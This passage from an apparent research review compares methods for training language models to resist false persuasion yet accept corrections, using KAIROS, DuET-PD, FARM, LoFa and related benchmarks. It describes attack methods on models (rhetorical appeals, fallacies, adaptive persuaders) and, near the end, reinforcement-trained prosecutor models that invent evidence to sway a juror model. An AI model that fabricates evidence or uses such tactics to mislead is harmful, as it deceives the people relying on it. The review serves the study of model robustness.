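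However, the SFT models could do worse than the untrained ones under hard opposition. Averaged over all conditions, SFT lowered resistance by 16.3 points and raised acceptance by 6.6, perhaps because the models learned to copy their peers. Copying would produce nearly perfect scores when the peers support a right answer or correct a wrong one, and poor scores when they push a plausible mistake.

SFT gives a model the right answer but no reason for choosing it. If the peers in the training examples were often right, the model could often have matched the target by copying them. Under GRPO the model has to produce its own reasoning, which may make it less likely to copy.

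GRPO's gains in the hard case were much smaller than SFT's in the easy one. Qwen2.5-14B's resistance rose from 54.0% to 57.7%, so the trained model still lost more than 40% of its right answers. The share of errors it corrected rose from 13.9% to 16.7%. The starting resistance matches that for peers who had always agreed before, so this was probably the hardest setting.

The choice of training questions mattered too. Song and colleagues tried training only on questions about which the model was unsure, or only on those it usually got wrong. Training Qwen2.5-14B on the questions it usually got wrong left its solo accuracy at 73.0% but cut its accuracy among peers to 52.2%, compared with 58.4% for the untrained model and 71.5% for GRPO on all the questions. A model trained mostly on its own mistakes rarely gains by keeping its first answer, so it may learn not to keep it. The balance between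 right and wrong starting answers therefore seems to matter in reinforcement learning, as it does in PBT's preference data.

### Does GRPO make small models more robust?

Song and colleagues describe GRPO's effect on robustness differently in two versions of their paper. In the 2025 version, they concluded that the most accurate form of GRPO reduced relative robustness, their term for how well accuracy holds up among peers. The version published at ICLR in 2026, retitled *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, reports in its abstract that carefully configured GRPO improved both robustness and overall performance in smaller models. The effect depends on the model and the type of training, as shown by the change in accuracy from answering alone to answering among peers.

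| Model | Untrained | GRPO without peers | GRPO with peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.8 | −8.9 | −3.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −4.1 | −7.9 | −4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −6.2 | −15.1 | −4.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.0 | −7.7 | −6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −5.6 | −12.1 | −4.9 |

GRPO with peers in the prompt reduced the loss in every model compared with GRPO without peers, but only in Qwen2.5-7B and 14B compared with no training. The two 3-billion-parameter models became much more accurate but slightly less robust by this measure. In the 2026 version, however, "smaller" refers to all models up to 32 billion parameters.

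GRPO gave every model more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct, so a model can lose more accuracy among peers without having become worse at handling them. Before training, peers barely changed Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy, partly because it had so few right answers to lose.

The effect of the confident prompt also depended on model size. In models of up to 32 billion parameters, the prompt increased the average relative loss among peers from 5.7% to 11.3%. In larger models, it turned a 3.6% loss into a 0.1% gain. The larger models weren't trained in this study, so it can't show whether GRPO would still help them.

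### Which subjects improved

The averages hide large differences between the nine test sets. The next table compares the untrained models to those trained using GRPO with peers, again averaged over the five models.

| Test set | Untrained: alone, among peers | GRPO: alone, among peers | Gain among peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 31.7%, 35.1% | 60.5%, 57.7% | +22.6 |
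| LiveCodeBench (code) | 42.9%, 41.3% | 62.8%, 56.0% | +14.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) | 54.8%, 50.3% | 71.8%, 64.8% | +14.5 |
| MacGyver (is it solvable?) | 64.4%, 53.5% | 73.0%, 67.0% | +13.5 |
| BrainTeaser (lateral thinking) | 45.8%, 42.8% | 53.1%, 53.0% | +10.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (professional knowledge) | 58.0%, 49.2% | 67.0%, 58.9% | +9.7 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 64.1%, 58.4% | 70.0%, 65.1% | +6.7 |
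| Social IQa (social situations) | 71.2%, 62.8% | 72.7%, 65.6% | +2.8 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 61.8%, 67.1% | 59.2%, 58.0% | −9.1 |

The largest gains came in mathematics, code and reasoning puzzles, where a model can work out the answer. Most of those gains also appeared when the models answered alone. On LiveCodeBench, the closest thing to a new subject, accuracy rose by 20 points alone and 15 with peers, so the ability to solve the questions clearly transferred. But after training, the models scored about 7 points lower with peers than alone, compared with less than 2 points lower before.

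On TruthfulQA, by contrast, training made all five models less accurate among peers, by 7 to 11 points. The peers had raised average accuracy by more than 5 points before training, but lowered it slightly afterwards. Solo accuracy fell by only 2.6 points on average, so most of the drop came from how the models responded to the quiz when it included peers and history.

This is the clearest case in KAIROS of training that helped on most subjects and hurt on another. It fits the earlier expectation that misconceptions would be especially hard for a model that judges answers by how plausible they seem. A model that reasons before answering might also start from a peer's wrong answer and reason its way to a familiar falsehood. Song and colleagues tested neither explanation. Breaking down the TruthfulQA results by peer behaviour would show whether the models had become easier to mislead or harder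 to correct.

### Holistic DPO on knowledge and safety

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* comes closer to measuring resistance and acceptance as defined here. Its test, DuET-PD, contains 1,300 questions from 13 MMLU-Pro subjects and 946 from SALAD-Bench, a collection of safety questions. The model answers each question, and a persuader then argues against the answer for three turns, defending the most plausible wrong option if the model was right and the right option if it was wrong.

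Every message begins by claiming that a particular answer is correct. GPT-4o-mini then adds one of six kinds of argument: logic, evidence, an expert's endorsement, an institution's endorsement, positive emotion or negative emotion. A seventh condition only repeats the claim. After each turn, the researchers check the model's answer outside the dialogue, as Xu and colleagues did.

Untrained models already behaved quite differently in the two domains. GPT-4o, from 2024, kept 48.9% of its right answers on the knowledge questions and accepted 85.3% of corrections. On safety it kept 87.5% and accepted only 26.3%. The trade-off moved almost entirely from one side to the other with the subject. (The 27.32% that the paper reports for GPT-4o under misleading persuasion is a share of all knowledge questions, including those it got wrong at first.)

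The researchers used DPO to train two versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both learned from examples of answering correctly before any persuasion and of refuting a misleading argument. The balanced version, called Holistic DPO, also learned from examples of accepting a valid correction. GPT-4o-mini wrote the ideal replies. Each question produced 42 preference pairs, with two per turn for each technique, one for the reply and one for the answer that followed.

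The table gives both rates after three turns. It also includes results for versions trained on part of the data and for a simple instruction to be cautious and accept only correct information.

| Method | Preference pairs | Knowledge: resistance, acceptance | Safety: resistance, acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | none | 3.4%, 98.7% | 5.8%, 71.7% |
| Cautious instruction | none | 5.2%, 98.6% | 19.0%, 87.3% |
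| Resist-only, 20% of data | 5,404 | 27.9%, 92.3% | 86.4%, 64.8% |
| Resist-only, 40% of data | 10,764 | 75.8%, 50.2% | 98.0%, 10.4% |
| Resist-only, all data | 25,610 | 93.4%, 14.4% | 99.3%, 1.2% |
| Holistic, 20% of data | 10,234 | 15.7%, 96.5% | 75.4%, 86.4% |
| Holistic, all data | 48,332 | 26.5%, 89.4% | 86.0%, 70.3% |

Holistic DPO worked well on safety questions. The model went from abandoning nearly every right answer to keeping 86% of them, and its acceptance rate was almost unchanged. The paper's main result, a rise in accuracy under misleading persuasion from 4.21% to 76.54%, comes from these questions. That measure counts every question, so it equals initial accuracy multiplied by resistance. Training also raised initial accuracy from 72.0% to 89.0%. Without that increase, the final figure would have been about 62%, so around 15 points of the rise came from answering more questions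 correctly before the persuasion began.

On knowledge questions, the same model still gave up almost three quarters of its right answers, and its acceptance fell by 9 points. Accuracy under misleading persuasion rose only from 1.25% to 9.93%. Counting both kinds of persuasion, final accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 63.1% for the untrained model.

Full resist-only training looks far worse on knowledge, where its final accuracy was 43.2%. On safety, it finished at 89.6%, ahead of Holistic DPO's 84.3%. Both models started near 90% on safety, so they had few errors to correct.

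The partial-data results weaken the case that balanced examples are necessary. Resist-only training on a fifth of the data used about a ninth as many preference pairs as full Holistic DPO but produced almost the same rates, and on knowledge both rates were slightly better. But doubling the resist-only data cut acceptance on safety from 64.8% to 10.4%, while Holistic DPO's results changed gradually as its data grew. The balanced examples seem to have done more to protect the model from too much training than to improve its ability to tell right arguments from wrong ones.

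More Holistic data also did little to improve that ability. On safety, going from 20% of the data to all of it raised resistance by 10.6 points and lowered acceptance by 16.0. The two acceptance rates being compared come from slightly different questions, because each version is tested for acceptance only on questions it had answered wrong. For full Holistic DPO on safety, there were about 52 such questions.

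### The shortcut in the safety questions

Holistic DPO may have worked better on safety because the right answer is easier to recognise. One question is about how to open a bank account under a fake identity. Two options describe ways to do it, and the third recommends talking to a financial adviser. A model can pick the third without understanding the persuader's arguments. If it learns to always choose the safe option, it will resist misleading persuasion, accept valid corrections and do better on its first attempt.

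The results of the cautious instruction support this explanation. On safety, it raised both rates by more than 13 points, although the immediate-answer prompts that Hussain and Nielbo tested had barely changed the sum of the two rates. The instruction had almost no effect on knowledge, because telling a model to be cautious reveals part of the answer to a safety question but not to a chemistry question.

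The training data may also have taught the model to behave differently in the two domains. The Holistic set is nearly balanced overall, with 583 questions that Llama first got right and 541 that it got wrong. Its initial accuracy was much lower on knowledge than on safety, however, and the researchers kept that accuracy similar in the training and test halves. The approximate numbers in training are therefore:

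| Domain | Questions that teach resisting | Questions that teach accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 240 | 410 |
| Safety | 340 | 130 |

The trained model also leaned towards accepting on knowledge and resisting on safety. It may have partly learned to recognise the subject and give the response that was usually right for it. The untrained model's strong tendency to yield could also explain the knowledge results, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Balancing the examples within each subject would remove the possible shortcut of responding by subject.

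### What a test on a new subject would need

The researchers split DuET-PD by question, with 1,124 for training and 1,122 for testing. All 13 knowledge subjects and all six safety categories appear in both halves, in almost equal numbers. Both halves also share the seven persuasion techniques and the model that wrote most of the arguments. Holistic DPO's results therefore show transfer to new questions in subjects the model was trained on. The paper reports no test of the trained model on another dataset.

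KAIROS provides somewhat better evidence, because its test questions come from different collections than its training questions. GRPO's gains on code and professional knowledge make it unlikely that the models had only memorised a style of question. But the training data included every broad category, and Song and colleagues didn't train on three categories and test on the fourth.

Such a test would have to report both rates, because a general tendency to yield or hold firm may transfer more easily than a balance between them, as it did in *Resist and Update*. In *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, DPO training made models give either more or less weight to the user's statements relative to their own, and both changes carried over to conversations outside the training domain. A change of this kind could raise resistance on a new subject without improving judgement.

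DuET-PD's data would make the missing experiment easy to run. The researchers could train one model on only the knowledge questions and test it on safety, then do the reverse, using equal numbers of resisting and accepting examples in both cases. The format and the persuader would stay the same, so a drop in the rate of resisting or accepting would be due to the change of subject. Training on safety and testing on knowledge would be the harder test, since a habit of picking the safe option would be useless on knowledge questions.

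## Misinformation with rhetorical appeals, and bare challenges

Besides changing partners and subjects, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested their PBT models against polished arguments for false claims and against someone merely doubting their answers. The largest model did very well on both tests, but the smallest became much easier to mislead on one set of questions.

### How the FARM test works

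Xu and colleagues' misinformation test, FARM (short for "Fact to Misinform"), contains 1,500 questions that GPT-4 could answer correctly. The questions come in equal parts from BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions; Natural Questions, which asks for short facts; and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions.

Xu and colleagues used the Natural Questions items twice, with different kinds of false claim. The claim in NQ1 only denies the right answer, while the claim in NQ2 puts forward a specific wrong one. For the Bible question about the whale, an NQ1 claim would be that it wasn't Jonah, and the NQ2 claim is that it was Noah. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025) tests whether models choose the specific wrong answer that a message supports, so it leaves out NQ1.

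Each conversation starts with the bare false claim. If the model keeps its right answer, up to three longer messages follow, all appealing to logic, all to the speaker's credibility or all to emotion. In a fourth version, the persuader just repeats the claim. The misinformation rate after four turns is:

misinformation rate = questions answered right at first and wrong at the end / questions answered right at first

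A model that switches from a right answer to "don't know" doesn't count as misinformed, so subtracting the misinformation rate from 100% can overstate resistance.

In late 2023, the rate was 20.7% for GPT-4, 50.1% for ChatGPT and 78.2% for Llama-2-7B-chat. Logic was the most effective approach in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and credibility in the other five.

### PBT's results by question set

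Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used the logical appeals for their main results. They trained each version three times with different random seeds. The table gives the mean misinformation rate and standard deviation across the three runs, in percent. The untrained models varied by less than 3 points.

| Model and training | NQ1 (denial) | NQ2 (rival answer) | BoolQ | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
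| Mistral-7B, untrained | 51.1 | 52.0 | 41.8 | 31.1 | 44.0 |
| Mistral-7B, resist-only | 14.7 ± 12.7 | 17.0 ± 20.0 | 22.1 ± 23.4 | 14.6 ± 8.7 | 17.1 |
| Mistral-7B, PBT | 24.4 ± 12.4 | 49.0 ± 6.7 | 38.6 ± 7.3 | 55.2 ± 4.9 | 41.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 73.7 | 46.1 | 64.8 | 32.8 | 54.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, resist-only | 18.1 ± 12.6 | 17.7 ± 13.8 | 56.1 ± 19.0 | 27.7 ± 3.7 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PBT | 32.7 ± 15.5 | 30.2 ± 16.0 | 45.7 ± 22.5 | 44.8 ± 13.1 | 38.4 |
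| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained | 76.0 | 56.9 | 72.0 | 38.5 | 60.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, resist-only | 22.5 ± 37.1 | 9.2 ± 14.8 | 26.5 ± 5.5 | 2.4 ± 2.5 | 15.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, PBT | 9.6 ± 3.7 | 16.1 ± 4.1 | 37.5 ± 13.7 | 27.5 ± 8.1 | 22.7 |

The paper also gives a spread beside each average, such as ±3.5 for Llama-3.1-8B after PBT, but these figures seem to be a mistake. They match the standard deviation of the four spreads in the same row, which doesn't measure how much the average varied between runs. If each run did equally well or badly on all four sets, the true spread could be as large as 16.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 7.8 for Mistral-7B and 7.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. The 38-point improvement in Llama-3.1-70B is far too big to be noise. The 16-point improvement in Llama-3.1-8B is less certain, and the 2-point change in Mistral-7B is indistinguishable from zero.

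PBT more than doubled Mistral-7B's resistance on trivia, but that gain did not transfer to this test. The next table compares the two tests.

| Model | Rise in resistance on the balanced trivia test | Fall in misinformation rate on FARM |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.7 points | 2.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.6 points | 16.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.9 points | 38.1 points |

All three models learned to resist in trivia dialogues, but how much this helped on FARM depended on the model. This may be because a larger model knows enough to apply the plausibility rule successfully to more questions, though that is only a conjecture.

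### Denials, rival answers and misconceptions

NQ1 and NQ2 use the same questions, so a difference between them should come from the kind of false claim. PBT lowered the misinformation rate much more on NQ1, where the persuader only denied the right answer. The rate on NQ1 fell by 27 points in Mistral-7B, 41 in Llama-3.1-8B and 66 in Llama-3.1-70B. On NQ2 it fell by 3, 16 and 41 points in the same models.

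The plausibility rule would produce this pattern, because a bare denial gives the model no rival answer to compare with its own. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 choose the most suitable wrong option for NQ2, so many of the rival answers there probably seem plausible.

NQ1 also improves the averages. Without it, PBT would have raised Mistral-7B's average misinformation rate from 41.6% to 47.6%, but Llama-3.1-70B's would still have fallen by 29 points.

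PBT did worst on TruthfulQA. The misinformation rate rose from 31.1% to 55.2% in Mistral-7B and from 32.8% to 44.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. It fell in Llama-3.1-70B, but by only 11 points, the smallest improvement on any of the four sets. Mistral-7B's rise is about five times the spread between runs, so it is probably real. Llama-3.1-8B's rise is slightly smaller than the spread and could be due to chance.

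Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B with the other two appeals as well:

| Appeal | Average: untrained, PBT | TruthfulQA: untrained, PBT |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 54.4%, 38.4% | 32.8%, 44.8% ± 13.1 |
| Credibility | 48.5%, 31.9% | 26.4%, 35.8% ± 13.8 |
| Emotion | 48.1%, 32.3% | 29.1%, 38.3% ± 12.0 |

On TruthfulQA the rate went up under all three appeals. The three increases are not independent evidence, because if a training run happened to produce an easily persuaded model, that model would do badly under each appeal.

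The average rate fell by about 16 points whichever appeal the persuader used. PBT had used all three appeals in training, and all the FARM conversations open with the same bare claim, so the similar drops may not show robustness to different styles of argument. If Llama-3.1-8B often gave in at that first turn, the appeals would have had little chance to make a difference, but Stengel-Eskin and colleagues don't report results turn by turn. In the 2023 experiments, the bare claim alone misled models on 4.1% to 63.4% of questions.

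The accepting half of the training data seems to be responsible for the poor results on TruthfulQA. Resist-only training lowered the rate there in every model, while accept-only training raised it, to 62.9% in Mistral-7B, not far above that model's 55.2% after PBT. But the PBT models learned from equal numbers of both kinds of example, and on the other three sets their misinformation rates fell. There are several possible explanations for why TruthfulQA is different, and the paper tests none of them:

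- The false answers are popular myths, the expected weak point of the plausibility rule. TruthfulQA was also the exception to GRPO's gains in KAIROS, although that method doesn't use PBT's data.
- The untrained models may have had some protection that PBT removed. All three were harder to mislead on TruthfulQA than on any other set, perhaps because their developers had trained them not to repeat well-known myths. PBT may have weakened that habit by teaching them to reconsider whenever another speaker disagrees.
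- The answers are longer. PBT's training questions have answers of a few words, whereas TruthfulQA's options are often whole sentences. A comparison learned on names may not work well on sentences.

Measuring how plausible each model rates the true and false options, before and after PBT, would help distinguish the first explanation from the others.

### What FARM rewards

On average, resist-only training did better than PBT in all three models, as expected from a test in which every persuader is wrong. The result for Llama-3.1-70B is still surprising, because the resist-only version had a misinformation rate of only 15.1% on FARM but kept just 50.7% of its right answers on the balanced trivia test, fewer than the untrained model's 54.5%.

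The scoring probably explains part of this contradiction. Some resist-only runs had learned to refuse, which counts as losing a right answer on open trivia questions, but on FARM a model can avoid being counted as misled by choosing "don't know". The paper doesn't report how often the models chose this option, so it could also account for some of PBT's improvement.

The resist-only results also varied widely between runs. For Llama-3.1-70B on NQ1, the standard deviation of 37.1 points is larger than the mean of 22.5%, so at least one run must have been far easier to mislead than the others. PBT results for this model were much more consistent, which matters to anyone who can train it only once.

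### "Are you sure?"

The second test challenges the model's answer without offering an argument or a rival answer. The model answers one of 1,000 trivia questions and is then told "I don't think so. Are you sure?" It responds, then has to give a final answer. The method comes from Laban and colleagues (2023), who found that such challenges often made models abandon their answers. The table gives accuracy before and after the challenge.

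| Model | Untrained: before, after | Accept-only: before, after | PBT: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 53.5%, 31.9% | 53.7%, 34.7% | 50.0%, 47.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.6%, 34.4% | 59.3%, 54.2% | 54.7%, 52.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 73.1%, 40.1% | 65.2%, 55.7% | 73.2%, 73.4% |

When challenged with only a few words of doubt, the untrained Llama-3.1-70B lost 33 points, so it must have given up at least 45% of its right answers. It gave up about the same share in the balanced trivia test, where it faced wrong answers backed by arguments. After PBT, the 33-point loss disappeared.

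The smaller models also became much steadier, losing only 2 to 3 points after the challenge, but their initial accuracy was lower than before training. Mistral-7B's initial accuracy fell by 3.5 points, which is within the 6.6-point spread between runs. Llama-3.1-8B's fell by 6.9 points, more than twice its spread of 2.8.

Whether PBT improves accuracy overall depends on how often someone challenges the model. PBT lowers Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 6.9 points when nobody does and raises it by 18.0 when somebody does, so the loss and gain balance when people challenge about 28% of its answers. For Mistral-7B, they balance at about 18%. Llama-3.1-70B has no such loss, because its initial accuracy didn't change.

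Surprisingly, accept-only training, which teaches a model only to give in, reduced Llama-3.1-8B's loss from 27.2 points to 5.1. One explanation is that the model had learned to adopt an answer proposed by another speaker, and "Are you sure?" doesn't contain one. This also fits PBT's good results on NQ1, where the persuader offers no alternative either. It doesn't fit Mistral-7B, which still lost 19 points after accept-only training.

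Accuracy before and after the challenge can't show how well a model uses the second chance. The same challenge follows right and wrong answers, so a model could correct some errors, lose as many right answers, and show no net change. Llama-3.1-70B's net gain of 0.2 points could mean that PBT stopped nearly all changes of answer, or that good and bad changes cancelled out. Since the challenge contains no information, keeping the first answer is usually reasonable.

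### Training models to name the tactic

Teaching a model to recognise a manipulative tactic, name it and keep its answer is a more direct approach than PBT, which never labels arguments as manipulative. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tried this with six models from 2024.

Huang and colleagues examined how different persuasion strategies affect models that simply answer yes or no (RQ1), what happens when the models must also rate their confidence from 0 to 5 (RQ2), and whether fine-tuning helps (RQ3). They scored the fine-tuned models both with and without the confidence rating.

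The questions come from BoolQ, from PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, and from a hate-speech dataset called LatentHatred. As in FARM, the persuader repeats a false claim or supports it by logic, credibility or emotion for up to four turns. Six additional tactics modify these messages or the prompt:

- attributing the message to a member of the model's own group, or to a supervisor
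- rewriting the message more politely, or adding statistics
- telling the model in its system prompt that it has low self-esteem, or a certain level of confirmation bias

When models stated their confidence, their average resistance fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. Stating confidence lowered GPT-4o-mini's resistance on BoolQ by 42 points when the message was attributed to a supervisor. It raised Mistral-7B's resistance on the same dataset by 36 points when the persuader used no additional tactic.

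Huang and colleagues collected cases in which a model had given up a right answer. They used 400 per model for fine-tuning and kept 100 for testing. The target response gives the correct answer, names the tactic, explains that rhetoric doesn't change the facts and repeats the answer at the end. The table compares this training with an instruction to keep correct answers despite persuasive arguments. The figures are resistance rates as defined here, because the questions are yes-or-no and the score covers only initially correct answers.

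| Model | Plain answer: untrained | Plain answer: instruction | Plain answer: fine-tuned | Stated confidence: untrained | Stated confidence: instruction | Stated confidence: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% | 46.0% | 90.3% | 98.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% | 27.2% | 71.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% | 21.6% | 40.4% | 33.9% |
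| Qwen-2.5-7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% | 19.4% | 20.5% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% | 11.4% | 34.4% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% | 15.6% | 14.4% | 30.5% |

Fine-tuning made GPT-4o-mini almost impossible to mislead but left the Llama models below 14% in the plain-answer condition. The instruction beat fine-tuning in 7 of the 12 comparisons. (The 63.1% for Qwen-2.5-72B is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 71.3%. Huang and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned version of this model without the six additional tactics.)

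The uneven results may reflect differences in training procedure as well as differences between the models. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, which had the one near-perfect result, through OpenAI's own service. They fine-tuned all the open models with QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a compressed copy of the model.

The training format also differs from the test. In training, the model reads one message and writes a short explanation, whereas in the test it may face four messages in a row, and a hidden check then takes the first word of its answer as its choice. The Llama models may have learned to write the explanation without becoming less likely to choose the wrong word when they had to answer immediately. This is speculation, but it would be easy to test by letting the models explain themselves before answering.

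It is also unclear how much the models learned about tactics. The labels cover the six additional tactics but not the underlying appeals to logic, credibility and emotion. In the paper's worked example, the message invites the reader to imagine the relief of knowing that a baby's hair is safe, but the target response is that the message uses "no special persuasive tactics". The published template contains only the question and the message. If the researchers followed it exactly, models had to name "esteem manipulation" without seeing the system prompt that contained the manipulation.

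### What Huang and colleagues held out

The 100 test questions for each model were new, and a check found no overlap with the training questions. Training and testing were otherwise the same. The training examples came from all three datasets and from conversations with and without each of the six tactics, and GPT-4o wrote the messages for both stages. The results therefore measure transfer to new questions, but not whether a model that has learned to recognise five tactics can resist a sixth.

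The study also did not test whether the models accept true corrections. In every training response the model keeps its answer, and in every test conversation it starts with a right answer and faces pressure to adopt a wrong one. In this report's terms, this is resist-only training with an explanation attached. Huang and colleagues did check that the fine-tuned models could still answer questions before any persuasion, and accuracy ranged from 79.1% to 98.8%, but a model can answer well on its own and still reject every correction.

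That possibility makes the 98.6% for GPT-4o-mini hard to interpret. The model may have learned to recognise manipulation, or it may have learned never to change its answer, like the resist-only model in *Resist and Update*. A test could distinguish the two by reversing some of the conversations, so that the model starts with a wrong answer and the persuader argues for the right one. If the persuader used the same tactics, the test would also show whether the model now dismisses true claims because they come with emotional language or an appeal to authority.

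### Arguments of an unfamiliar kind

A newer benchmark, LoFa, contains the kinds of argument that these training methods left out. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, built it from FARM's questions by generating 19,492 arguments for the false answers, each using one of ten logical fallacies. To deal with FARM's shared first turn, they first show the model the bare false claim and drop the question if the model accepts it. Otherwise, they present up to three fallacious arguments.

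They tested six released models, none of which had PBT or similar training. The table gives the share of NQ1 questions on which a model still hadn't given a wrong answer after three arguments, for four of the ten fallacies. As in FARM, expressing uncertainty doesn't count as a wrong answer.

| Model | Straw man | Equivocation | Appeal to authority | Slippery slope | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
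| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.7% | 14.9% | 42.2% | 61.3% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 30.9% | 7.8% | 67.3% | 79.1% | 60.5% |
| GPT-4 | 61.5% | 65.3% | 39.2% | 81.2% | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.5% | 92.2% | 74.0% | 86.6% | 90.4% |

A straw man attacks a distorted version of the opposing claim, and equivocation uses one word in two senses. Both worked very well on the Llama models, while GPT-4 was most vulnerable to appeals to authority. The larger Llama model did better on average but worse on equivocation.

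The type of argument mattered far more in LoFa than in FARM. On NQ1, the untrained Llama-3.1-8B's misinformation rate varied by 8 points across FARM's logic, credibility and emotion appeals, from 65.4% to 73.7%. The same model's score varied by 46 points across LoFa's ten fallacies. Success against FARM's three appeals may therefore be a poor guide to how a model would handle other arguments. The comparison is imperfect because LoFa's arguments also mix true facts from Wikipedia with invented ones, and some fallacies may make invented facts more persuasive than others do.

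LoFa is unusually well suited to testing PBT. It uses the same questions as FARM and includes the untrained versions of two of the three models that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained, so running the PBT versions on it would show directly whether the training helps against unfamiliar arguments. However, all of LoFa's arguments currently support false answers, so it would test whether models resist false answers but not whether they accept correct ones.

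Newer models can also yield to emotional appeals. In a conversation reproduced in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 at first rejected the claim that the Earth is flat, but accepted it after the user stopped arguing about the facts and made the exchange a matter of personal trust. One conversation can't show how often this happens, but it includes a change of approach that FARM's prewritten messages don't allow.

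## Persuaders that adapt to the listener

A scripted persuader sends the same kinds of message whatever the listener replies, and nobody chose those messages for their effect on that listener. FARM, LoFa and the six techniques in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* are all scripted. An optimised persuader uses evidence of what works. Its developers may train it on messages that changed a listener's answer, or it may change its approach based on the listener's replies.

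Two listeners can have the same misinformation rate on a scripted test but differ greatly in how well they resist a persuader that adapts. Suppose each gives up 10% of its right answers. The first yields to one message in ten on every question, so a persuader with eight independent attempts would succeed on 57% of the questions, and one that had learned which messages work could succeed almost every time. The second always gives up its right answers on the same 10% of questions and never on the others, so adapting would gain the persuader nothing. A model that judges answers by plausibility should be closer to the second, provided that the messages don't change how plausible the answers seem.

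### Training persuaders on their successes

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, trained three open models to choose among eleven psychological strategies for persuading a listener to accept a false claim. The claims came from CounterFact, a set of simple facts paired with false alternatives. The researchers used messages that had worked and messages that had failed on the same fact as preference pairs for DPO. They trained on 3,000 facts and tested on another 1,919. The table shows how often the listener gave the false answer.

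| Persuader | Untrained, free choice | Trained, free choice | Untrained, told to use its best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.0% | 30.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44.4% | 40.8% | 55.3% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 68.1% | 69.6% | 76.1% |

When the persuaders chose their own strategies, training improved two of them by less than 2 points and made the third worse. Telling an untrained model which strategy to use worked much better than training in all three cases. Ju and colleagues also tested the trained models with instructions to use each of the strategies. Llama improved under every instruction, by up to 12.7 points, but Qwen did worse in 8 of the 12 conditions, counting the one where it chose its own strategy.

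The listener was probably the same model as the persuader, since the untrained scores match those of an earlier experiment with that set-up. The paper doesn't make clear whether the trained persuaders faced the original model or the trained version. If they faced the trained version, the changes could partly come from the listener. The persuaders write for a particular fact and never see a reply, so they adapt to the question more than to the listener.

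Reinforcement learning has produced much stronger persuaders. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. The persuader plays a prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence, and the listener plays a juror. After each of the prosecutor's three messages, the juror replies and states its probability of convicting. The prosecutor sees the reply and the probability before writing the next message. Its reward is almost entirely the rise in the juror's probability of convicting.

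The prosecutors were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, open models from 2025, and the juror was the larger and newer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. When the juror started at a 10% probability of convicting, the untrained Qwen3-4B raised that probability by 49 points on average and the untrained Qwen3-8B by 37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points, to about 96%.

The prosecutors did this partly by inventing claims, about one per game before training and more than six afterwards. In an 1804 murder case, for example, the evidence described a ghost scare that had alarmed Hammersmith for weeks, and a prosecutor claimed that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing. This carried over to two settings that weren't in the training, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

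The trained prosecutor invented evidence more often when the juror was more stubborn. Invented evidence appeared in 73% of its games when the juror started at 50%, and in nearly all of them when the juror started at 10%. Training that only raises a listener's resistance may therefore lead a persuader that keeps learning to invent more. However, this juror's stubbornness came from its starting profile, and the persuader might adapt differently to a listener trained to be stubborn.

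In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning against listener models made even a small model, the open Llama-3.2-3B from 2024, a better persuader.

### Adaptation or just more attempts

A persuader that adapts during an attack isn't always better than one that chooses its strategies at random. Cai (2026), in *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion*, gave a persuader eight attempts at each of 50 facts from CounterFact. The listener kept no memory between attempts. The full version of the persuader diagnosed why the last attempt had failed, then either refined its argument or started again with another approach. It got the listener to give the false answer at least once on 45 of the 50 facts. A persuader that chose strategies at random and kept no memory of earlier attempts succeeded on 48.

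Three facts out of 50 are too few to show that random choice is better, but the result does show how much repeated attempts can raise the success rate. A persuader that succeeded on only a third of its attempts would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent tries. DeepSeek-Chat played the persuader, the listener and the judge. As the judge, it classified between 15% and 21% of the successful replies as following the instructions in the message without adopting the false belief.

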